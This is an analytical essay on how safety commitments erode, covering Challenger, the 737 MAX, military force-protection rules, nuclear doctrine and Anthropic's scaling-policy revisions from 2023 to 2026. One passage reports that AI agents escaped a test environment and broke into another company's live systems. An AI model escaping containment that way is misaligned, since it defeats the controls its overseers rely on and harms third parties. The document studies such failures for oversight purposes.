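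Feynman reports that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for a mature solid-fuel rocket, or about 1 in 25 for a shuttle, which has two.

| Chance of disaster on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
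| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 25 (two mature solid rockets) | 38% |
| 12 in 100 | 5% |

The safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so they should hardly have changed anyone's mind. To support the managers' figure with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a disaster. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

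This calculation also makes Mulloy's case look stronger than it was because it treats all flights as alike. None of the 24 had launched with rings colder than 53°F. It leaves out the rings' many near misses too. A company that releases 24 AI models without a catastrophe is in a similar position if the 25th can do things the others couldn't.

### Drift that nobody approves

NASA granted its exceptions in writing, but limits can also give way when nobody asks for an exception. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a general model of how this happens in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe. People are always trying small variations in how they work. Managers cut costs to avoid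 bankruptcy and staff save effort to avoid exhaustion, and both pressures tend to push practice towards the boundary of safe operation.

On the imaginary ferry, the company might cut ten minutes from the time in port, and the mate might save another five by checking the hatches from the deck above. Neither has broken a promise or requested a waiver. They feel the tight timetable every day, but they can't see how close they are to an accident. Each layer of protection can also hide the loss of another, since a badly closed hatch may make no difference for years if the ship has good pumps.

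Vaughan explains how people can study a warning and accept it. Rasmussen adds a reason why many small changes, made by people who may never meet, go in the same direction. He doubted that a wider safety margin would solve the problem, since the same pressures could use it up, much as some drivers use better brakes to go faster. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people doing the work. The weakness of his model is that almost any accident can be made to fit it, because nobody can usually measure how far an organisation is from the boundary until it has crossed it.

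Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, examined a case in which the written rules stayed the same. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The helicopters were supporting an international operation to protect the Kurds. According to the fighter pilots' orders, no friendly aircraft would enter the zone until the fighters had searched it. But helicopter crews had long been entering first, and inside the zone they kept using a radio frequency and an identification code meant for flights outside it. Controllers in a radar plane had got used to leaving the helicopters largely to themselves.

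In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook called this practical drift, the slow separation of what people do from the written procedure. Each group had adapted the rules to suit its own work, which did no harm on most days. But each assumed the others still followed the original rules, and that became disastrous once their safety depended on one another. NASA's engineers knew about the burned rings and argued about what they meant, whereas hardly anyone in Iraq knew how many rules the groups had stopped following, so a review of any one group could have missed the danger. The Iraq case is decoupling of policy from practice more than erosion, because nobody cited a safety measure as permission to ignore the rules.

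All three authors developed or tested their ideas by studying accidents, so their work leaves out organisations, such as the US Navy's submarine programme, that have kept their limits under similar pressure.

### The 737 MAX and the AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are drifting in the same way. They take four mechanisms from the earlier research: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the weakening of independent oversight. They illustrate these with Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX.

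To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing modified the old 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when it pointed too steeply upwards. Regulators could then approve the aircraft as a version of the existing 737, which spared airlines the cost of simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that found the regulator's managers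 had overruled their own engineers.

The case is a good example of a safety measure that helped a company get permission and then became dangerous itself, but a weaker example of normalised deviance. Boeing expanded MCAS before the aircraft entered service, so no run of safe flights with the software could have reassured anyone, although the older 737's record may have. The absence of disaster also can't explain why the aircraft kept flying for more than four months after the first crash.

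When Barkett and colleagues turn to AI, they mix facts about the industry with conclusions that depend on the comparison:

| Mechanism | What they document | What they infer by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | A few companies compete hard, and governments treat AI as a matter of national power | People who want to delay a release must now prove that it is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to |
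| False assurance from success | Models pass standard tests and still behave in worrying ways that the tests miss | Each release without a catastrophe lowers the standard for the next |
| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned and publicly accused their employers of putting products first | Warnings fail to reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weakening of oversight | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Self-assessment will fail as it did at Boeing |

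The inferences are plausible, but there is no AI equivalent of the Challenger hearings, which produced thousands of pages of testimony about who knew what before each launch. In the most striking recent event cited, OpenAI reported that AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's live systems. This was a serious failure, but OpenAI investigated and disclosed it. It would become an example of normalised deviance if OpenAI took the limited damage as a reason to run similar tests with the same weakness.

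Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI developers are in a worse position because all four mechanisms are at work together, whereas they appeared one at a time in the historical cases. But Vaughan found that production pressure, reassurance from earlier flights and structural secrecy worked together at NASA. A better reason for concern is that AI has no clear equivalent of the unburned ring. Anyone could see that a scorched O-ring was not what the designers intended, but it is often hard to tell whether an odd answer from a model is a warning.

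They concede that "consistency is not proof" and that their evidence fits equally well with companies learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were. But awareness may not help much. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book on Challenger came out, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the investigators' report echoed the findings on Challenger, and a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears that she couldn't believe "we did this again".

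Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from drift. Developers who are learning would revise their safety frameworks when new safety information appears, and make their thresholds more precise or stricter. Developers who are drifting would revise them after competitive events, and make the wording more permissive. Zhu's count of weakened commitments covers only the direction of change. Timing will often be hard to interpret, partly because developers don't announce every change. A rival's new model is a competitive event, but it can also provide safety information, for instance by showing that people rarely misuse an ability or that a safeguard doesn't work. A developer that loosens a threshold the following week might be responding to either.

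## Military safeguards that displaced the doctrine they served

Military doctrine is an armed force's written account of what it is trying to achieve and how its members should go about it. It guides a general roughly as a published commitment guides a company. Outsiders can check doctrine more easily than most commitments because officers teach it, argue about it in journals and publish new editions. If a safeguard starts to replace the doctrine, someone will probably complain in print.

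### Troops who stayed behind the walls

In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. American forces left the country within six months, and many officers and politicians concluded that the public would not tolerate deaths on a humanitarian mission. When about 20,000 American troops entered Bosnia at the end of 1995 to enforce a peace agreement, their commanders therefore emphasised force protection, the military's term for keeping its own people safe. The troops lived in fortified bases, and when they left them they wore helmets and body armour and travelled in convoys of at least four vehicles. British soldiers in the neighbouring sector walked around town in berets.

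The doctrine behind the deployment was that an outside force would make Bosnia safe enough for its people to live together again. This required some contact with them. Soldiers are more likely to hear that someone has threatened a family that has just come home if they patrol on foot than if they travel in a convoy. NATO troops could also detain anyone they encountered who had been indicted for war crimes, but they made no such arrest until July 1997. Soldiers who seldom left their vehicles were unlikely to encounter suspects.

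The commanders had a sound reason for their caution, because a government that wants to keep troops abroad long enough to protect anybody has to worry about how many of them die. In *Losing on the Home Front*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues used surveys from eight NATO countries with troops in Afghanistan and found that soldiers' deaths increased the public's demand for withdrawal. When deaths happened around the time of major sporting matches, which left newspapers and broadcasters less room for other news, the press covered them less and the effect on support for the war was significantly weaker.

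The same worry shaped NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March to stop Serbian forces from attacking the province's Albanian majority. For most of the campaign, its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres), out of reach of light anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles. No NATO airman died in combat during the 78 days of bombing. In the same period, Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo, and pilots at that height could do little to stop men going from house to house. On 14 April, NATO aircraft bombed a column of refugees near Djakovica that pilots had mistaken for a military convoy, killing about 70. NATO then let some pilots fly lower to identify their targets.

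Defenders of the altitude rule have a good case. A committee of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the campaign in 2000 and found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences. Height makes little difference to a guided bomb aimed at a bridge, though it makes it much harder for a pilot to tell a tractor from a tank. NATO also had 19 member governments, and the capture or death of a few crews might have led some of them to call for a halt. Yugoslavia gave way, its forces left Kosovo in June, and most of the refugees soon went home. On this reading, the safeguard kept the alliance in the war until it achieved its purpose. Nobody can test that claim, and the eventual success came too late for people whom the bombing was supposed to protect in April.

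### The manual and the directive

By 2006 American troops in Iraq had a similar problem in a much more violent setting. Many lived on large bases and drove out and back in armoured vehicles. That December the U.S. Army and Marine Corps issued a new field manual, FM 3-24, *Counterinsurgency* (2006), under the names of Lieutenant Generals David Petraeus and James Amos. It treated winning the population's support as the goal and listed paradoxes for officers trained in conventional war. One reads: "Sometimes, the more you protect your force, the less secure you may be."

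EBSCO's *Army Field Manual 3-24 & Counter-Insurgency Warfare* explains that troops who stay in enclosed camps may alienate themselves from the people they are there to protect. A shopkeeper who saw someone bury a bomb then has no soldier he knows well enough to tell, and insurgents can move around at night unobserved. As more bombs go off under vehicles, the army orders thicker armour and fewer patrols. Each decision can look sensible to an officer who has just lost someone, but the shopkeeper then sees even less of the soldiers.

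In the extract published by the University of Chicago Press, the manual warns officers to use its paradoxes to stimulate thought, not as a checklist. For example, the advice to use less force does not apply when the enemy is "coming over the barricades".

In 2007 American units in Iraq moved out of the big bases into small outposts in the neighbourhoods. About 900 American troops died that year, the most in any year of the war, and just over 300 died the year after. This fits the paradox, which predicts that soldiers who accept more risk for a while will then be safer. But the United States had also sent some 30,000 extra troops, many Sunni tribes had changed sides, and a large Shia militia had declared a ceasefire, so the outposts can account for only part of the fall in deaths.

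In Afghanistan, protecting soldiers conflicted with protecting civilians mainly in the use of air strikes. A small patrol under fire from a walled compound could call in an aircraft to bomb the compound, often with a family inside. International forces reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, 39% of the civilians killed that year. In May 2009, an air raid on the village of Garani during a long firefight killed at least 26 more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), American investigators found the strikes lawful but recommended that troops put avoiding civilian casualties first when there was no direct or imminent threat.

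General Stanley McChrystal took command in June and issued a tactical directive at the start of July. *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reproduces the parts NATO released. McChrystal allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which remain secret. Afghan forces would lead any entry into a house, and foreign troops would not fire on a mosque except in self-defence. Troops could still call for air power to save their own lives if they had no other effective option. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described the goal as limiting such strikes to cases where troops were in imminent danger of being overrun.

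McChrystal accepted that restraint would put soldiers at risk, but he argued that an alienated population would put them at much greater risk. He wrote that although the Taliban could not defeat his forces militarily, "we can defeat ourselves". Researchers soon tested this causal claim.

### Six more attacks in six weeks

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Luke Condra and colleagues (2010) used the international force's own records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties over about fifteen months from January 2009. They compared Afghan districts where international forces had harmed civilians with districts that had similar past trends in violence but no such incident. In a district of average size, a typical incident, which caused two civilian casualties, led to about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks.

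Condra and colleagues found that violence rose slowly, and only in districts where civilians had been harmed. They took this as a sign that people were joining or helping the insurgents out of revenge. If people had simply stopped giving information to the troops, attacks should have risen almost at once, and if insurgent propaganda had spread the anger, attacks should have risen in other districts too. Matching on past violence can't rule out every other explanation, since an army about to launch an offensive may both harm more civilians and meet more resistance.

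Suppose each extra attack has a 1 in 50 chance of killing a soldier. Six extra attacks would then kill 0.12 soldiers on average, so an air strike that harms two civilians protects the force as a whole only if it saves more than 0.12 lives in the patrol that called for it. A strike will easily do that for a patrol about to be overrun, but not for one that could walk away from a few rifle shots, even if everyone in that patrol feels safer afterward. Because this calculation counts only soldiers' lives, it would justify something like McChrystal's rule even to a commander who gave no weight to the civilians.

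The result does not hold everywhere. Condra and colleagues found no similar reaction in Iraq, although Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, did find that Iraqis gave coalition forces fewer tips after government forces had accidentally killed civilians. The deaths therefore still hurt the coalition, but in a different way. In Chechnya, the political scientist Jason Lyall (2009) compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it had spared, and found that insurgent attacks fell by about 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Cruelty can evidently suppress resistance in some places, so a commander who wants to protect civilians for their own sake has to be prepared for cases where doing so brings no military advantage.

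Many soldiers thought the directive asked too much of them. When Petraeus took over in July 2010, he reviewed it and concluded that it was generally sound but that some officers lower down had added restrictions of their own. This is understandable in a hierarchy where everyone wants a margin in case something goes wrong, and it is much the same excess of caution that Merton saw in the officials who held up Bernt Balchen's citizenship. In August Petraeus issued a new version, which, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*, barred subordinate commanders from tightening the rules without his approval.

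Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda, a former officer, later reported that civilian casualties caused by the international force fell by 41% between 2010 and 2012, while American losses in ground fighting fell by 22%. These figures are evidence against the fear that protecting civilians must mean more soldiers die. But Petraeus was defending his own record, and 2010 was the deadliest year of the war for American troops, so almost any later year would compare well with it. A UN report linked the 2012 fall in total civilian deaths partly to reduced ground fighting.

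### A ceiling for the Air Force

Doctrine for nuclear war was weak in a different way, because it gave no reason to stop buying weapons. In May 1962 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, told NATO ministers in Athens that in a nuclear war the alliance should mainly try to destroy the enemy's armed forces, as it would in any other war. If both sides spared cities, they might save 75% of the people who would otherwise die. He gave a shorter version of the speech publicly in Ann Arbor, Michigan, a few weeks later.

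McNamara then asked the armed services what they would need to carry this out. According to Charles Fairbanks's chapter in *Getting MAD* (Sokolski, 2004), a history of assured destruction, they wanted a new high-altitude bomber, new long-range missiles, a missile launched from aircraft and a system for shooting down incoming missiles. American missiles were so inaccurate that planners had to allot between 4 and 14 of them to a single hardened Soviet silo. Every silo the Soviet Union added would therefore justify more missiles. William Kaufmann, an adviser who had worked on the Athens speech, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* that McNamara kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

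His staff provided a ceiling on the number of nuclear weapons. They decided that the United States needed enough to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry, a standard they called assured destruction. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises.

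| One-megaton warheads that reach their targets | Soviet citizens killed | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

The first hundred warheads destroy 59% of Soviet industry and the second hundred another 13%. Going from 400 to 800 adds just one percentage point, because there are hardly any industrial cities left to hit. About 200 warheads meet the standard. The standard seems to have been based more on these diminishing returns than on any knowledge of what would deter the Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith themselves called the standard a judgement reached by the secretary of defense and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public.

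The calculation may also have done little to determine the number of missiles. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, examined McNamara's plans in an October 1963 note that the State Department has since published. In 1961 the Pentagon had justified its missile programme by the need to attack Soviet forces. In 1962 it stressed limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 it stressed assured destruction. The planned number of American missiles went from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972 over those years, while the list of Soviet targets became somewhat shorter. Kaysen suspected that if he criticised the latest argument, Enthoven would find another and keep the figures.

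Kaysen mainly objected to the plan for 1,200 Minuteman missiles instead of 950. Under expected conditions, the larger force would kill 71% of the Soviet population and the smaller one 68%, a difference nobody could think important. The Pentagon's case rested on a pessimistic scenario in which the figures were 30% and 25%, but six things had to go wrong for that to happen. If each was as likely as not, the chance of all six was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The extra missiles would cost about a billion dollars over five years. Kaysen treated the six as independent, which favours his argument, since a mistake about Soviet defences could easily go with a mistake about Soviet missiles.

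Assured destruction still limited purchases, as its designers wanted. That December, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, budget director Kermit Gordon used McNamara's own analysis to question any Minutemen beyond 950. The force stopped at 1,000, although the Air Force had lobbied for thousands.

### How a yardstick came to be taken for a strategy

Henry Rowen, who had worked under McNamara, stresses in his introduction to Sokolski's volume that the Pentagon described assured destruction as a "capability" and not as a plan for operations. It was a standard for how large a force to buy, and it left open how that force would be used in a war.

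McNamara helped blur the difference. In a 1967 speech, he said the United States had to possess "an actual and a credible assured-destruction capability" to deter an attack on itself or its allies. His annual statements to Congress gave the percentages, and little else was available to the public or even to many officials. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the country had no detailed national policy for using nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, so the yardstick came to serve as one. By the mid-1970s, a committee of the U.S. Congress referred at a hearing to "a declared nuclear policy of mutual assured destruction" that the government was only then leaving behind. Keith Payne, a strategist who thinks the formula offers false precision, complained in a paper posted by Brookings (2012) that a generation of officials had learned to think about deterrence this way.

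The confusion had practical effects. If the aim is to be able to destroy cities, more accurate missiles add nothing, and missile defences threaten the other side's ability to do the same. Fairbanks thinks this reasoning weakened calls for greater accuracy. The reasoning also fitted the 1972 treaty in which the two superpowers agreed to severely limit missile defences. Meanwhile, the US Navy gradually developed submarine missiles accurate enough to attack hardened silos. Harvey Sapolsky, in another chapter of the same volume, points out that officials rarely discussed this openly because assured destruction was still the official policy.

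The main objection to calling this a change of doctrine is that nuclear war planners never followed the assured destruction yardstick. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published a 1964 review of the guidance for the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American war plan. The plan had five options, two for striking before an expected Soviet attack and three for retaliating. All five targeted Soviet nuclear forces, and only one included cities and industry as targets in their own right. In 1969 the smallest option aimed about 1,750 weapons at Soviet nuclear forces, several times the number that assured destruction required. Only 11% of the strategic force was assigned to cities and industry. McNamara later said that he and the president could have improvised something smaller in a crisis, but he conceded that he "never did modify" the plan.

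The two did not stay entirely separate, however. The planners of 1964 wanted their largest option to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies, and they suggested using deaths as the main measure of success, which sounds much like the language of McNamara's staff. That measure was hard to apply to China, where killing 30% of the people would have meant 212 million deaths. Since 84% of the population lived in the countryside, there were far too many villages to bomb. The planners proposed a lower standard of 30 cities, 30% of the urban population and half the industrial floor space, and concluded that this would also leave China no longer a viable nation.

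Some historians give assured destruction more weight. *Assured Destruction*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, describes McNamara as moving abruptly in 1963 from avoiding cities to threatening their certain destruction. This can be true of his threats, though it was not true of the war plan, and threats are part of a deterrent strategy. But if war had come in 1965, officers would have followed the plan.

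### Moyn's argument about humane war

The third case concerns a commitment much wider than any one army's doctrine. After two world wars, the United States and other countries accepted in the UN Charter that they would not use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A separate body of law, including the Geneva Conventions, limits how armies may fight once a war has begun. In *Humane* (2021), Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, argues that American efforts to improve the conduct of war weakened the effort to prevent it. His argument has five steps:

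1. People who are appalled by war can try to prevent or end it, or they can accept that it will happen and try to make it less cruel.
2. Cruelty is one of the main things that turn people against a war, so a less cruel war is easier to tolerate.
3. After Vietnam, and especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American lawyers and activists put most of their effort into making war less cruel.
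4. Governments adopted many of their demands. They replaced invasions and torture with drones, special forces and legal review, and presented the result as a cleaner way to fight.
5. The public then had less reason to object, and the people who might have led an anti-war movement were busy with the rules. The wars went on with no clear end.

The first step of Moyn's argument is fairly uncontroversial. Providence's 2021 review notes that the two movements roughly follow an old legal division between the law on going to war and the law on how to fight it. Moyn draws the second step from Leo Tolstoy. In *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei argues on the eve of battle that armies should stop taking prisoners, since men would then fight only for something worth certain death. Moyn does not want crueller wars. In *The fight for humane war*, the legal scholar Keenan reads him as wanting people to see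 lasting peace as a third possibility, besides endless humane war and short brutal ones.

Moyn's best evidence concerns the years after 2001. Michael Ratner, who led the Center for Constitutional Rights in New York, began by opposing the war on terror and ended up mostly fighting its abuses. President Obama banned torture in 2009 and greatly expanded drone strikes, with lawyers closely involved. By then, much of the public argument was about whether a strike had hit the right person rather than whether the United States should be at war in the country where it landed. Jacobin's *How Liberalism Justifies the Forever Wars* (2021) quotes Moyn describing the resulting kind of war, in which one side has "complete immunity from harm" and takes great care over whom it kills on the other.

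A strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how care can serve as a justification. An American drone hit a car that analysts had watched for hours and believed belonged to a bomber. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said a few days later that he thought the procedures had been followed correctly and that it was "a righteous strike". On 17 September the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid group. *Remembering the Crime of War* (2021), an essay, presents the strike as one of many in which the supposed threat did not exist, and quotes Moyn's remark that talk of precision helps Americans "take the bait of war".

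### Did humane rules keep the wars going?

Moyn's critics mostly accept that the two trends coincided. The historian Jackson Lears, writing in The New York Review of Books (2022), finds it convincing that peace disappeared from public debate as arguments for humane war became more common. But he objects that Moyn does not show how one led to the other. Lears argues that Americans have long treated the aims of their wars as sacred, and that this alone would discourage people from questioning them. He also thinks Moyn exaggerates how much choice people like Ratner had. A lawyer could get a court to hear a prisoner's case, but no judge was going to order the United States to end the war on terror.

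Other factors could have kept the wars going even if nobody had cared how the army treated prisoners. Congress had passed a broad authorisation for the use of force in 2001 and never repealed it. The country had no draft, the government borrowed to pay for the wars instead of raising taxes, and few Americans knew anyone who was fighting.

The comparison with force protection creates a further difficulty for Moyn. Drones spare pilots and, supposedly, bystanders, so we can't tell from their record which of the two made the public so tolerant. The study by Fetzer and colleagues suggests that the deaths of a country's own soldiers matter a great deal. There is less reason to think voters would have revolted over the deaths of foreigners. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about an imaginary war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city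 would kill two million civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. A clear majority approved of the strike. People often give bolder answers in a survey than they would stand by in a real war, but the result gives little reason to think that cruelty to foreigners reliably turns the public against a war.

Historical evidence also counts against the second step. Moyn describes the colonial wars of the 19th and early 20th centuries as extremely brutal, yet some lasted for years without much protest at home. He could fairly reply that the public seldom saw the brutality, while photographs of Vietnam helped turn Americans against that war. But this makes the effect of cruelty depend on publicity. Since campaigners for humane war spend much of their time publicising atrocities, they may strengthen opposition to a war as well as weaken it. The political theorist Michael Walzer has argued that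 humane rules are a first step towards peace. Moyn answers, "Sometimes, sometimes not," according to The National Interest's *How Humane Wars are Inhumane*.

Just Security's *Polemical Pacifism* quotes Moyn's response to another critic, the legal historian John Witt, that he has never written history "as anything but politics by other means". This political purpose doesn't make him wrong. But he has shown only that it was possible to care about how the United States fought and stop asking whether it should fight, not that caring about how it fought caused people to stop asking.

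### Which cases are erosion?

The air strikes in Afghanistan before July 2009 come closest to meeting all four conditions for erosion. The 2006 doctrine put protecting the population first. Air support let small units work in hostile villages without losses that voters at home would not accept. Commanders then bombed houses with families in them, citing their troops' safety, with no evidence that this still served the population. It is unclear whether the doctrine ruled out the strikes, because it advised restraint without forbidding anything in particular, and the strikes were often lawful. McChrystal evidently thought they violated its purpose, since he wrote his directive to enforce much the same doctrine. If he was right, this was erosion, and a later commander largely reversed it.

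Bosnia and Kosovo fit this pattern less well. NATO had made no promise that ruled out armoured convoys or high-altitude bombing, so the troops' caution did not justify anything forbidden. Bosnia is better described as a case of goal displacement, because keeping soldiers safe became an aim in itself and the mission suffered. Even that description is uncertain for Kosovo, since nobody has shown that flying lower would have stopped the expulsions.

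Assured destruction is a case of decoupling rather than erosion. Its designers adopted it to restrain the armed services. It changed how politicians, officials and the public described the strategy, but it did not lead planners to abandon military targets. This kind of decoupling is unusual because the declared policy changed while the practice mostly stayed the same.

If Moyn is right that making war more humane helped it continue, this is the most serious example of erosion here, because the commitment at stake was to avoid war itself. But American governments justified their strikes legally as self-defence and cited precision mainly to reassure the public. Calling this erosion would require showing that they could not have kept fighting without that reassurance, which neither Moyn nor his critics have done.

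## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. The case is unusually easy to follow because the company published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and its employees argued about the changes in public.

### How the promise changed

The first RSP defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft of a model's weights. The models of 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, and Anthropic left the levels above that largely undefined. Under this scheme, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safeguards its models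 required. Scaling means training larger and more capable models, so the commitment covered development as well as release.

The commitment had one narrow exception. GovAI recounts that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with mediocre safeguards would not have qualified.

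Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this with the broader escape clause that Mowshowitz quotes, which an ordinary competitor could trigger. The clause was still limited by its rationale that Anthropic would add little to the risk in that case. The clause appeared in a footnote, while the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

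On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. The company's own plan includes the existing ASL-3 safeguards. The old policy had presented security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves as Anthropic's own obligation at higher levels, but the new version only recommends it to the industry.

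| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | What would let it go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Its safeguards fall short of the level its models require | An "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It lacks the safeguards that a capability threshold requires | A rival at or near the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | Losing the lead, or one such rival without strong safeguards |

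Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to delay unless a rival behaved badly. Version 3.0 requires delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or every relevant rival behaves well. In either case, Anthropic must also have strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the total risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. If that argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. The goals aren't binding, but the company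 promises to grade itself on them in public and to try not to lower them merely because it has failed to reach them. By April it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it keeps users' data.

### Smaller changes before the big one

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what the next level of danger required. It dropped this promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the original promise included tests for early warning signs, while the newer policy had only broad descriptions of the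 next thresholds. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

Days before the same release, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The threats excluded from the standard had been limited to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now included all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the model's filters, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That may well be right, but the release depended on the ASL-3 safeguards, and the company redefined them just before it needed them. The imaginary developer Larch did something similar when it lowered its pass mark and kept its filters "in place". Karnofsky has since written that some staff believed the standard should stop even a skilled colleague with authorised access, and that this was unrealistic in the time they had. This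 suggests that feasibility mattered as well as the analysis of risk.

A third change, more awkward for the company, removed a threshold for AI research ability. Under version 2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold. It admitted that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

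### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Some critics regard the RSP as the second promise Anthropic broke. They understood the company to have said in its early years that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning it would study the most advanced models without being the first to build them. By 2026 its models were at or ahead of the frontier.

The evidence for this earlier promise is mostly people's memories of conversations. Mowshowitz says he was himself under the impression that Anthropic had made it, and he quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier". Habryka had many such conversations too, but he concedes that most of the evidence is private. Many employees disputed that the company had broken any such promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly supports the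 critics. He thinks talk of not pushing the frontier did significantly more to recruit safety-minded people than the RSP did.

It is well established that a number of people believed this and that Anthropic did little to correct them. It is much less clear whether the company ever promised it, since nobody has produced a published text. The written pause commitment is therefore a better test case.

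### Why the company changed its mind

Anthropic's official reason was that a careful developer that stopped alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and denied that the change was a U-turn. In the new policy, Anthropic also acknowledged that it was not yet in this situation. In February 2026 it was preparing for the possibility that a reckless rival would overtake it while a threshold held it back.

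Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for a year, gave more weight to the policy's design. He thought the old RSP had worked well where it set an ambitious but reachable goal. Making models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons takes cooperation between teams with different managers and priorities, and he believes they would not have managed it without a published standard to meet. The next levels had no such effect, because they seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years, and Karnofsky thought the company could achieve it that soon only by pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope for the best.

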